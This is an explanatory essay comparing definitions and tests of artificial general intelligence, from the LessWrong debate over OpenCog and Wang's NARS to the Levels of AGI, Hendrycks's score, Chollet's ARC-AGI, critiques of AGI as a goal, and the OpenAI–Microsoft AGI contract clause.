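MOSES can also simplify programs as it goes. For example, "x and x and y" always gives the same result as "x and y", so there is no point in testing both. Looks and Goertzel explain in *Program Representation for General Intelligence* that a search which ignores such duplicates wastes much of its time on programs that differ only in how they are written.

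A search of this type can get stuck at a local maximum. Suppose it has to find a program that tells whether exactly one of two switches, x and y, is on. The program "x or y" gets three of the four possible cases right and fails only when both switches are on. No single change improves it, whether the change adds, removes or negates an input or swaps "or" for "and", so a search that accepts only improvements will never get past it. A search that also accepts equal scores can move to "(x or y) and not x", which also gets three cases right, and from there to "(x or y) and not (x and y)", which gets all four.

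By the time its developers wrote the README for OpenCog's *MOSES*, companies had used MOSES to analyse clinical and financial data, and OpenCog had used it to teach behaviours to virtual pet dogs. Using it to control robots in the real world was still a plan. The README calls MOSES a machine-learning tool that learns short programs, a much smaller claim than the one on LessWrong.

### What "eventually" requires

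A random search will eventually find a suitable program if every round has at least some fixed chance *p* of trying one, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The chance that it has still failed after *n* rounds is at most (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance of failure is about 37% after a billion rounds and about 0.005% after ten billion. The argument fails if the search can settle permanently in a region that contains no suitable programs, because the chance of trying one then falls to zero and more time does not help.

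The defender added the proviso that the search must not get stuck on local maxima, but dismissed this as "a software engineering problem". The whole claim depends on that proviso. Looks and Goertzel, who knew the method well, describe why it is hard to meet. Two programs that look almost the same may behave very differently, so finding a program that nearly works often doesn't help show where to look next. Programs also have no obvious maximum length. As a result, search over programs quickly runs into a combinatorial explosion, and guided search is sometimes no better than random sampling. Looks and Goertzel expect that finding complex programs will require fairly strong assumptions about which problems the system will face.

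MOSES could easily regain the guarantee by occasionally trying random programs, with no limit on their length, and running the slow ones for longer and longer. But the guarantee would then come entirely from the random attempts, and a few lines of code that only tried random programs in this way would have it too. MOSES adds only speed on some kinds of problem, and the defender had said that speed didn't matter.

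Even unlimited time would not be enough for "any goal". The search needs a fitness function, and for many goals nobody knows how to write one. Goertzel, Looks and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, give the example of searching for "interesting" patterns in the system's memory, where quantifying interestingness is itself a difficult problem. The search must also be able to retry after a failure. This is possible with a dataset or a virtual dog, but a robot testing random programs for crossing a road could be destroyed on its first attempt.

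### "Able to become good at X"

The argument resumed under another post, *Will AGI surprise the world?* A commenter whom another participant called Friedenbach estimated that AGI was one or two decades away, or two to five years with a well-funded project. The shorter estimate relied partly on the commenter's own simplified version of CogPrime, which the commenter had withheld as too dangerous to publish. One participant sensibly suggested sending it in confidence to a few long-standing members, who could say whether they found it convincing.

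Friedenbach also said that this architecture produced programs "faster, better, and cheaper" than human programmers could write the same ones. A critic replied that a pocket calculator works out cosines faster than Newton did, but that doesn't make it better at mathematics. The critic asked whether the system could write FizzBuzz from a description in English. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards, printing "Fizz" in place of multiples of three, "Buzz" for multiples of five and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. If that test was unfair because the system only did machine learning, the critic asked whether it could at least beat random forests, a standard learning method, on a standard benchmark.

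Other commenters pointed out that an AGI might start out like an alien, with no grasp of human language, and learn to understand people only much later. The critic accepted this, but still expected an AGI to be good at the sort of thinking people are good at. OpenCog's side replied with the best version of the view in either thread, which was that an AGI does not need to be good at any particular task X, but "must be able to become good at X" if this serves its goals and it has suitable inputs and enough processing power.

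This is clearly better than "eventually", because it concerns what a system can learn rather than what a search might find by chance. It also explains why failing at FizzBuzz today need not disqualify a system. But which systems qualify depends on how much processing power is "enough". If there is no limit, the random program generator qualifies again. If the limit is what a laboratory could provide, the claim becomes testable, and FizzBuzz is a reasonable test once the system has had some lessons and a few weeks of practice.

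The critic was wrong to think that machines would need at least 20 years to write code as well as a human programmer. By 2025, coding agents were already repairing faults in real software projects. But those agents run on large language models, so we can infer little about OpenCog's search from their success.

### Wang's more careful version

Pei Wang, who designed NARS, has worked out a version of the view that does not rely on unlimited time. He sorts AI projects by the aspect of human intelligence that they try to reproduce:

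| Aim | What the machine should share with people | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The workings of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory |
| Behaviour | The way people act and talk | ChatGPT, ACT-R, LIDA, MicroPsi |
| Capability | The ability to solve hard practical problems | Watson, AlphaGo, Cyc |
| Function | A set of abilities such as memory, reasoning and learning | Soar, OpenCog |
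| Principle | A general rule for doing the right thing | AIXI, NARS |

The six projects that OpenCog's defender listed fall into three different rows, so they are not all the same kind of system. The table also helps explain why the two sides could not agree. A weak system has failed if the aim is capability, but if the aim is a function or a principle, a system can have the function or follow the principle and still get poor results.

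Wang's own definition belongs in the last row. *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) traces it to 1995, and he has changed it little since. A system is intelligent, he holds, to the extent that it can adapt to its surroundings when it has "insufficient knowledge and resources". As *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) sets out, insufficient knowledge and resources means three things:

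- The system is finite, with too little memory to store everything and too little time to process it.
- It is open, so that it must deal with information and tasks that it did not expect.
- It works in real time, so that it has to respond before it has considered everything.

Adaptation means using past experience to predict what will happen and to allocate limited resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that for Wang, adaptation refers more to effort than to outcome, so an intelligent system may make the best possible use of what it knows and still fail.

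NARS tries to put this definition into practice. It attaches two numbers to each belief, a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*:

$$f=\frac{w^{+}}{w},\qquad c=\frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here *w* is the total amount of evidence, *w*⁺ is the part that supports the belief, and *k* is a constant, usually 1. If NARS has observed one swan and it was white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. The confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief.

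NARS reasons in small steps, choosing each one according to its current goals and knowledge. It can give a tentative answer early and revise it later, and it may answer the same question differently on another day. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024) compares its logic with OpenCog's and notes that NARS does not use prior probabilities. NARS therefore avoids a problem with AIXI, whose behaviour depends on its initial weights, though the designer of NARS still has to choose the parameter *k*.

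NARS has much more theory behind it than evidence of what it can do. Two papers assess its design rather than its performance. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) names it among the main general-purpose systems for reasoning with too little knowledge. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), which describes a rival system called AERA, adopts Wang's assumption about resources and rates NARS's powers of abstraction above AERA's.

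*Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) describes a practical use of NARS. The system receives the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles, combines them with background knowledge such as the weather and local accident records, and produces alerts for first responders. This is a sensible use for a system that must answer quickly from incomplete information. But it covers a single domain, with a knowledge base made for it, and doesn't show that NARS could move to an unrelated task without similar preparation.

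### Does the resource condition exclude enough?

Almost any exhaustive search meets the standard that OpenCog's defender set. A short program for universal search will find everything that MOSES could find, and it cannot get stuck on a local maximum. If OpenCog was an AGI in 2014 because of what its search would eventually find, then so was this program, which anyone could have written decades earlier.

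Wang's condition excludes the exhaustive searcher, which behaves as if it had unlimited time and may have no result by a deadline. Even if it were modified to report the best program found so far, it would still try programs in the same order regardless of its experience, so it would not be adapting. The condition also excludes AIXI, which assumes unlimited resources, so the agent with the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure would not count as intelligent under Wang's definition. Schmidhuber's OOPS is a borderline case because it searches through all programs but also reuses its earlier solutions.

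Simple learning programs are harder to exclude. The Roomba from the LessWrong argument has a small memory, must react before it hits the furniture, and improves its map with experience. It seems to fail only the requirement of openness, because nobody can ask it to sort videos. But Wang counts NARS as general because it can try any problem that it can *represent*, and a Roomba can do that too, though it can represent only problems about floors. Excluding the Roomba would require a minimum for how much a system must be able to represent, and the definition doesn't set one.

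Wang could reply that a Roomba has a little intelligence and NARS has more, since many researchers treat intelligence as a matter of degree. That seems right, but it weakens the claim that AGI is a distinct kind of system. Systems would differ in the range of problems they can take on, with no sharp line between general systems and the rest. The view would still be right that a system can take on a wide range of problems with little skill.

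Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson suggest another criterion, that a truly intelligent system does not follow a fixed algorithm when it solves a problem, so its way of solving the problem is not accurately repeatable. This excludes a conventional chess program, but the criterion is too broad. A program that picks its moves partly at random is not repeatable either, and nobody would call it more intelligent for that.

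The emphasis on effort also raises a practical difficulty, because a system could in principle qualify while failing at everything it tried. An outsider could not then tell it apart from a system that only appeared to be trying. The most useful evidence would be improvement with experience, especially on tasks the builders did not foresee. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* endorses a similar demand from the AI researcher François Chollet, that an intelligent agent should adapt to "unknown unknowns". Even claims about what kind of system something is therefore need a test, but it should measure how fast the system learns rather than how much it can already do.

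### The human infant

The best argument for the view is a comparison with a human baby. A newborn would fail nearly every test of ability proposed for AGI, but it would be odd to say that babies have narrow intelligence and only become general later. Friedenbach made the same comparison about the design in the second thread, which would be slow and inefficient at first but, like an infant, would spend much of its time "dreaming", or going over its memories and looking for ways to improve its own processes.

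The claim about OpenCog lacked two kinds of evidence that are available for newborns. People are confident that a newborn will learn to talk because billions of other babies have done so, whereas a new architecture has no such track record. Most babies also provide evidence of their own within about two years by learning to walk, recognise people and use words, in ordinary surroundings and with limited time and brain tissue.

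Future ability cannot be enough on its own, either. A fertilised egg may also grow into a competent adult, yet nobody calls it a general intelligence. The baby seems to count because it is already learning about many different things. It doesn't have to be able to adapt to every conceivable environment, and it probably couldn't. Looks and Goertzel observe that particular kinds of environment strongly influenced how human intelligence evolved, and they think a practical AGI will need a similar bias towards the problems it has to solve.

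The same case could be made for an artificial system with quite low scores, if it improved quickly at several unrelated tasks that nobody had prepared it for. The clinical, financial and virtual-dog applications of MOSES do not meet this condition, because each was a separate use of a learning tool and every search needed a fitness function. A single system would have to learn all of these tasks, and then learn one that its builders had not thought of.

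## The view that only demonstrated performance counts

Measuring how quickly a system learns requires running it, and many researchers apply the same rule to AGI as a whole. They think a system should be called an AGI only once it has done what an AGI should be able to do, and that neither a proof nor a promising architecture is enough. They can accept that an untested system might be an AGI while holding that nobody is yet entitled to call it one.

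The approach goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rejects the game itself, because it often shows how easy people are to fool and because language models already pass some versions of it. But the paper follows Turing in asking what a machine can do instead of whether it thinks. It argues that these are separate questions and that what a machine can do is much easier to measure.

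A system's design can also make it look less general than it is. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and an engineer who knew only that might reasonably have called them narrow. Predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world, however, as the journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that these models were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Testing corrects underestimates like the engineer's as well as exaggerated claims.

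### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its processes, so an AGI need not think as people do, resemble a brain or be conscious. Their reasons are partly practical, since scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious. They accept that better tools for looking inside models may one day make measures of process useful.

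The second principle is to measure generality and performance separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models could attempt many kinds of task, though they were barely articulate. The two measures form a grid, shown here with the examples that Morris and colleagues chose in September 2023.

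| Level | Standard | Narrow system | General system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
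| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

From the second level up, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is measured only against that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a general level, a system must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks add to its generality but are not required. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays at the Competent level but did mathematics and most other tasks at the Emerging level. They consider Competent AGI the closest match to most earlier definitions.

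The name "Emerging AGI" is a partial concession to people who would count a weak system of the right kind, and it has caused some confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the paper as denying that current models had reached any level of AGI, although the grid lists ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI. But ChatGPT qualified by attempting a wide range of tasks, so OpenCog could not have qualified in 2014 with an argument about what its search would eventually find.

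The principle most relevant to unbuilt systems is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". It is aimed at definitions such as the one in OpenAI's charter, under which an AGI outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A system might do all that work perfectly in tests while the law kept it out of every job. Morris and colleagues would still count it as an AGI, because they require a successful demonstration, not release to the public. "Potential" here means an ability shown in tests, whether or not anyone uses it. A system that exists only as a design can have potential only in Wang and Goertzel's looser sense of what a system might learn to do, so the principle does not support counting it as an AGI.

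One of the remaining principles is that tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if they are harder to score automatically. Another is that a series of levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars, is more informative than a single threshold.

Morris and colleagues did not supply a test, and left open which tasks it should include and how many a system must pass. Some of them returned to the problem with other Google DeepMind researchers in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give the system a varied set of private, independently audited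 tasks. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what share of them the system outperformed.

The new comparison group could change a system's standing considerably. Most adults cannot program, so a mediocre coding model would outperform most of the sample, whereas the earlier scheme would compare it with programmers. Burnell and colleagues profile three hypothetical systems but do not score a real one. They judge existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

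### A score out of 100

Hendrycks's team scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI*, which takes its structure from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people a range of tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who remember stories well also tend to remember lists well, for example, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the team's ten domains to a list of 16 broad abilities, from which the team dropped six physical or sensory ones.

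Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
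| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
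| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain score is a sum of smaller scores. GPT-5's 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning came from 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for working out what other people believe, and 1 out of 1 for planning. It did not earn the last point, which requires a system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses.

The team specified tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. A person decides whether a system can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the method from going out of date, but two careful graders may reach different totals. The published scores, however, are out of date. The project's *A Definition of AGI* website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the scores from the original paper.

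A total can also hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90 with no points for memory storage, a condition *A Definition of AGI* compares to amnesia. The paper therefore recommends publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, which a simple average does not guarantee. A system with 6 points in each domain has the same total, 60, as one with 10 points in six domains and none in the other four. One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root. The first system then scores 6 out of 10 and the second scores zero. GPT-5 also scores zero by this method because of its memory score. Whether to add or multiply depends on whether great strength in one area can make up for having no ability in another.

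The zero for memory raises a question about the whole approach, because language models can often compensate for poor long-term memory by keeping a very long text in view or looking things up with a search tool. If only capabilities matter, it is not obvious why these workarounds should score lower than real memory. Hendrycks's team replies that long texts take a lot of computation to process and fail when a task involves days or weeks of accumulated experience. This is a good answer because it points to a difference in what the system can do. It also means that a tester should check what the system remembers after several weeks and give it full marks if it succeeds, by whatever method.

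### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet had already argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill, however broad, is the wrong thing to measure. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew or could do from the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience.

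Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million. A test of skill would give them the same score. Chollet would rate the first program as far more intelligent, provided it did not start out knowing more about card games. He warns that developers can use unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice to make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks, even if it can hardly generalise at all.

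Joscha Bach, another of the field's early researchers, made a similar complaint about current models to Musser. In Bach's view, a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person does and learn much better from it. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker is more sceptical of the definition. The speaker doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence. This seems right. A person who could no longer learn but still had a lifetime's knowledge of medicine and law would have lost something important, yet most people would hesitate to say that no intelligence was left.

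The ARC-AGI tests put Chollet's idea into practice. ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A system that needs more actions than this has learned less efficiently.

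The test covers only part of the definition. It measures the actions a system takes inside a game, but not the enormous amount of text and practice used to train it. ARC Prize limits the advantage of this training by using unfamiliar games that require only basic knowledge of the world. Even so, a model that learns a new game as well as people do could have needed vastly more experience than any person to reach that point.

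### Three tests and no verdict on a design

The three approaches can easily rate the same system differently. The best language models of 2023 were Emerging AGIs on the scale of Morris and colleagues, but GPT-4, released that year, earned barely a quarter of the points that Hendrycks's team requires. A learner that mastered every new game in a few moves but knew no history, law or chemistry could do very well on Chollet's measure and badly on the other two. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, concludes that the approaches measure three different quantities rather than giving three estimates of one.

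Aguilera Briones then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only when the criterion was task performance, and failed under definitions based on psychological test profiles or learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might choose or score them differently. But further testing would not resolve a disagreement about what to measure.

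None of the three approaches gives a result for a paper design. With a quarter of its code written, Novamente had no answers for Hendrycks's team to mark, no performance to compare with that of skilled adults, and no game moves for ARC Prize to count. A score of zero would be wrong, because a zero, like GPT-5's for memory, describes what a working system could not do. Level 0 would also be wrong, because Morris and colleagues reserve it for things that are not AI, such as calculators. Chollet's definition is mathematical, so somebody might try to calculate a design's learning efficiency, but that would be a proof about an ideal system and would have the difficulties already seen with AIXI.

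These approaches also don't show that a design is *not* an AGI. According to Morris and colleagues, showing that a system falls short means finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, and nobody can do this with a system that doesn't run. People who hold the performance view treat an unbuilt AGI like someone who has never taken a driving test, who hasn't failed it but doesn't have a licence either.

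### What a test can get wrong

A test may fail to reveal an ability that a system has. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They rated it as an Expert narrow system but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it hard to write descriptions that produced its best pictures. Test results also depend partly on chance. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps.

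Testers can reduce the problem by varying the instructions, repeating each task and giving the system the tools it would normally have. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its harness, the software that supplies a model with memory, tools and instructions. They admit that the same model will seem more intelligent with a better harness, which is awkward because a person doesn't become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The ability then belongs to the model and harness together, so a claim about AGI should name both. Better tests could reveal a hidden ability in a system that runs, but not in a design that exists only on paper.

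High scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the answers. *A Definition of AGI* notes that companies sometimes train their models on data very similar or identical to the test. Krakauer points out that laboratories work to improve their results on known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that ordinary psychological testing lacks. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses only by looking up stored replies. The usual remedies are to rephrase the questions, write new ones, or keep the test private and have outsiders check the results.

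These precautions work well against memorised answers but less well against practice at one type of problem. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed a score of 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, the non-interactive predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 0.43% on the new games, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Developers may have tuned their models to the older format, or the new games may require other abilities, such as exploring and working out a goal. The two scores don't show which explanation is right, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all the new games with one of two harnesses. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the 85% score that GPT-5.5 could learn every kind of unfamiliar puzzle.

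The hardest objection to answer is that any test covers only a few of the tasks that a general system should be able to do. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that because of the "G" there will probably never be a single test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares one model, GPT-6 Astra, with a long list of proposed tests and finds that nobody has directly tried it on some of them. The achievements of other systems do not fill these gaps. The AGI Society rightly declines to credit Astra with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

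A system's results on a few tests are a good guide to its other abilities only if those abilities are correlated. Krakauer explains that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many there are. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, so a person's results on a few tests are a fair guide to the others. Krakauer looked for a similar factor in AI models, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards.

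Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. The correlations may also arise partly because training data overlap or because newer models tend to be better at everything. But if the decline is real, a claim of generality now needs results from more kinds of test than it did in 2023.

Morris and colleagues accept that no list of tasks can be complete, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. They would treat a system that passes the great majority, including the new ones, as general for practical purposes, on the grounds that any undiscovered failures would be too specialised to matter. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A pass mark below 100% is hard to reconcile with their rule that a system falls short if it cannot do things that people typically can.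 A system might pass 98% of the tasks and fail only at remembering yesterday's conversation, which nearly everyone can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that some tasks might be compulsory, but do not say which.

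## The view that the label should decide nothing, and the contracts and laws that use it

Anyone who sets a pass mark for AGI, or makes some tasks compulsory, has to decide which abilities matter most, and they can't decide this by running more tests. Some researchers conclude that people should stop asking whether a system is an AGI and ask narrower questions. On this view, the LessWrong argument over whether OpenCog was "technically an AGI" was not worth settling. The participants could have asked how long OpenCog took to teach a virtual dog a new trick, or how much work it took to move the same program from clinical data to financial data.

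### The case against AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse, and they deliberately don't define the term.

One trap is that a shared word hides disagreement. Two laboratories can both say they are working towards AGI when one wants to automate office work and the other wants a machine that learns new games quickly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see harm in everybody assuming that the goal is agreed, because then nobody argues about whether it is a good one. They do not object to the disagreement itself. People also disagree about what privacy means, and those arguments help the idea keep up with new technology.

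Vagueness also makes for bad science. The paper collects eight meanings of "generality" from the literature, including the number of tasks a system can do, whether people can train it for any task, and whether it copes with data unlike its training data. Researchers who don't choose among these meanings can put off deciding what their system is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this "generality debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who point out that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has none. This point applies directly to systems that are AGI only in principle.

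A goal can also be adopted for reasons that have little to do with its merits. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "economically valuable work", suits a company that has to raise money, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that economic value should come first in engineering or social policy. They are also wary of the ARC-AGI tests. The tests were partly meant to encourage more varied research, but they think the prize and the press attention have produced another leaderboard for people to compete on.

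They propose instead that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them, including users, experts from other fields and people the technology affects. If the field insists on a single goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit human beings.

That suggestion is at least as vague as AGI. Its proponents can reply that there are established ways to check whether a tool meets the needs of patients, for example, but none to check for general intelligence. But this reply works only once someone has specified which patients and which needs, because the checks test for those specific goals.

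An obvious objection is that researchers should replace a bad definition with a better one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out an account of AGI that avoids the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with separating several disagreements that other writers had treated as one. Their main reply is that people will project hopes and fears onto the term however carefully researchers define it, because "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong cultural associations. This is plausible, but they offer it as a worry and do not test it.

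Replacing the term "AGI" with a long list of specific goals could also lead researchers to lose sight of breadth. They took up the term because this had happened when they worked on separate tasks. The solution is probably to set specific goals for breadth as well. For instance, a laboratory could aim for one system that learns ten unrelated jobs, in a week each, without reprogramming. People would want to know whether the laboratory had succeeded, whatever they called the system.

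### Grading the definitions

Even if researchers gave up the word, others would go on using it to make claims that somebody has to judge. Aguilera Briones therefore asks which definitions are fit for that purpose. The resulting framework, DAF-AGI, grades a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- *Testability*: could independent judges agree on whether a system has passed?
- *Breadth*: does the definition require a wide range of abilities that the claimant cannot adjust after seeing the results?
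- *Autonomy*: does it state whether the system must act on its own initiative?
- *Comparison*: does it specify the people or the standard to beat?
- *Stability*: does it keep the same meaning over time?

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
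| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones assembled the first row from popular statements. The position of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sets no threshold, so it would get a low mark for testability and no other marks.

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones sensibly leaves this part unscored, because a company with an interest in the verdict may still write a good definition. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and can change it, and nobody has the job of certifying that a system meets it. The company could gain from an early verdict when it is raising money and from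 a late one when it wants to avoid regulation.

The claim that AGI had already arrived by 2025 was based on models outperforming a well-educated adult at many tasks. The framework helps explain why this claim sounded stronger than it was. A model that writes better essays than most graduates but forgets everything overnight beats the adult at a chosen task without matching the adult overall, which Hendrycks's team would require. The claim depended on applying a demanding standard to a convenient selection of tasks. Aguilera Briones could not reach a verdict under the charter's definition, because that would require evidence about how much human work the systems can replace.

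Aguilera Briones did all the grading alone, acknowledges that nobody knows whether other graders would give the same marks, and discloses a professional interest in the framework's adoption. Some marks look debatable. Chollet's approach gets a "high" for breadth because it demands success on unfamiliar tasks, but GPT-5.5 did well on one generation of his puzzles and failed almost completely on the next, so a single type of puzzle may be a narrower test than the mark implies. The audit is probably the more useful half of the framework, because most of its questions have factual answers that other people can look up.

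### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft made a great deal of money depend on the label. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. According to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, using the definition in its charter, and Microsoft's licences would not cover any such system. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by judging that a system met a very vague definition.

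In 2023 the companies reportedly added a profit figure to their definition of AGI, but press accounts differ on whether a system had to earn that amount or only be able to. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the original report, by The Information, which described AGI as systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* changed this to systems that "need to generate" the money. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* defined AGI as OpenAI actually generating $100 billion, though the writer mentions having no access to the original article. Futurism, relaying the Wall Street Journal, refers to models capable of generating the profits, as The Information did.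 The contract is private, but the best evidence suggests that it required only the ability to earn the money.

A claim that a system is capable of earning a given sum is a forecast, which an accountant can't check the way they would check actual earnings. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it then made $20 billion a year, it would need five years to accumulate $100 billion. Under the reported wording, OpenAI could have tried to argue years earlier that a model it already had would eventually earn that much. Microsoft could have replied that future profits depend as much on prices, competitors and computing costs as on the model.

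Neither version measures generality. A program that only discovered drugs might earn $100 billion, while a general system that its makers gave away would earn nothing. Futurism also relays that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would be narrow by most definitions in this field. Some Microsoft executives reportedly considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable".

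The two companies revised the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The published terms don't specify the panel's members or the standard they would apply (Microsoft, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI said its latest funding had not changed the agreement. Two months later, the companies amended it again and Microsoft published the new terms (Microsoft, 2026).

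| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to the technology | Until AGI | None |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through other clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

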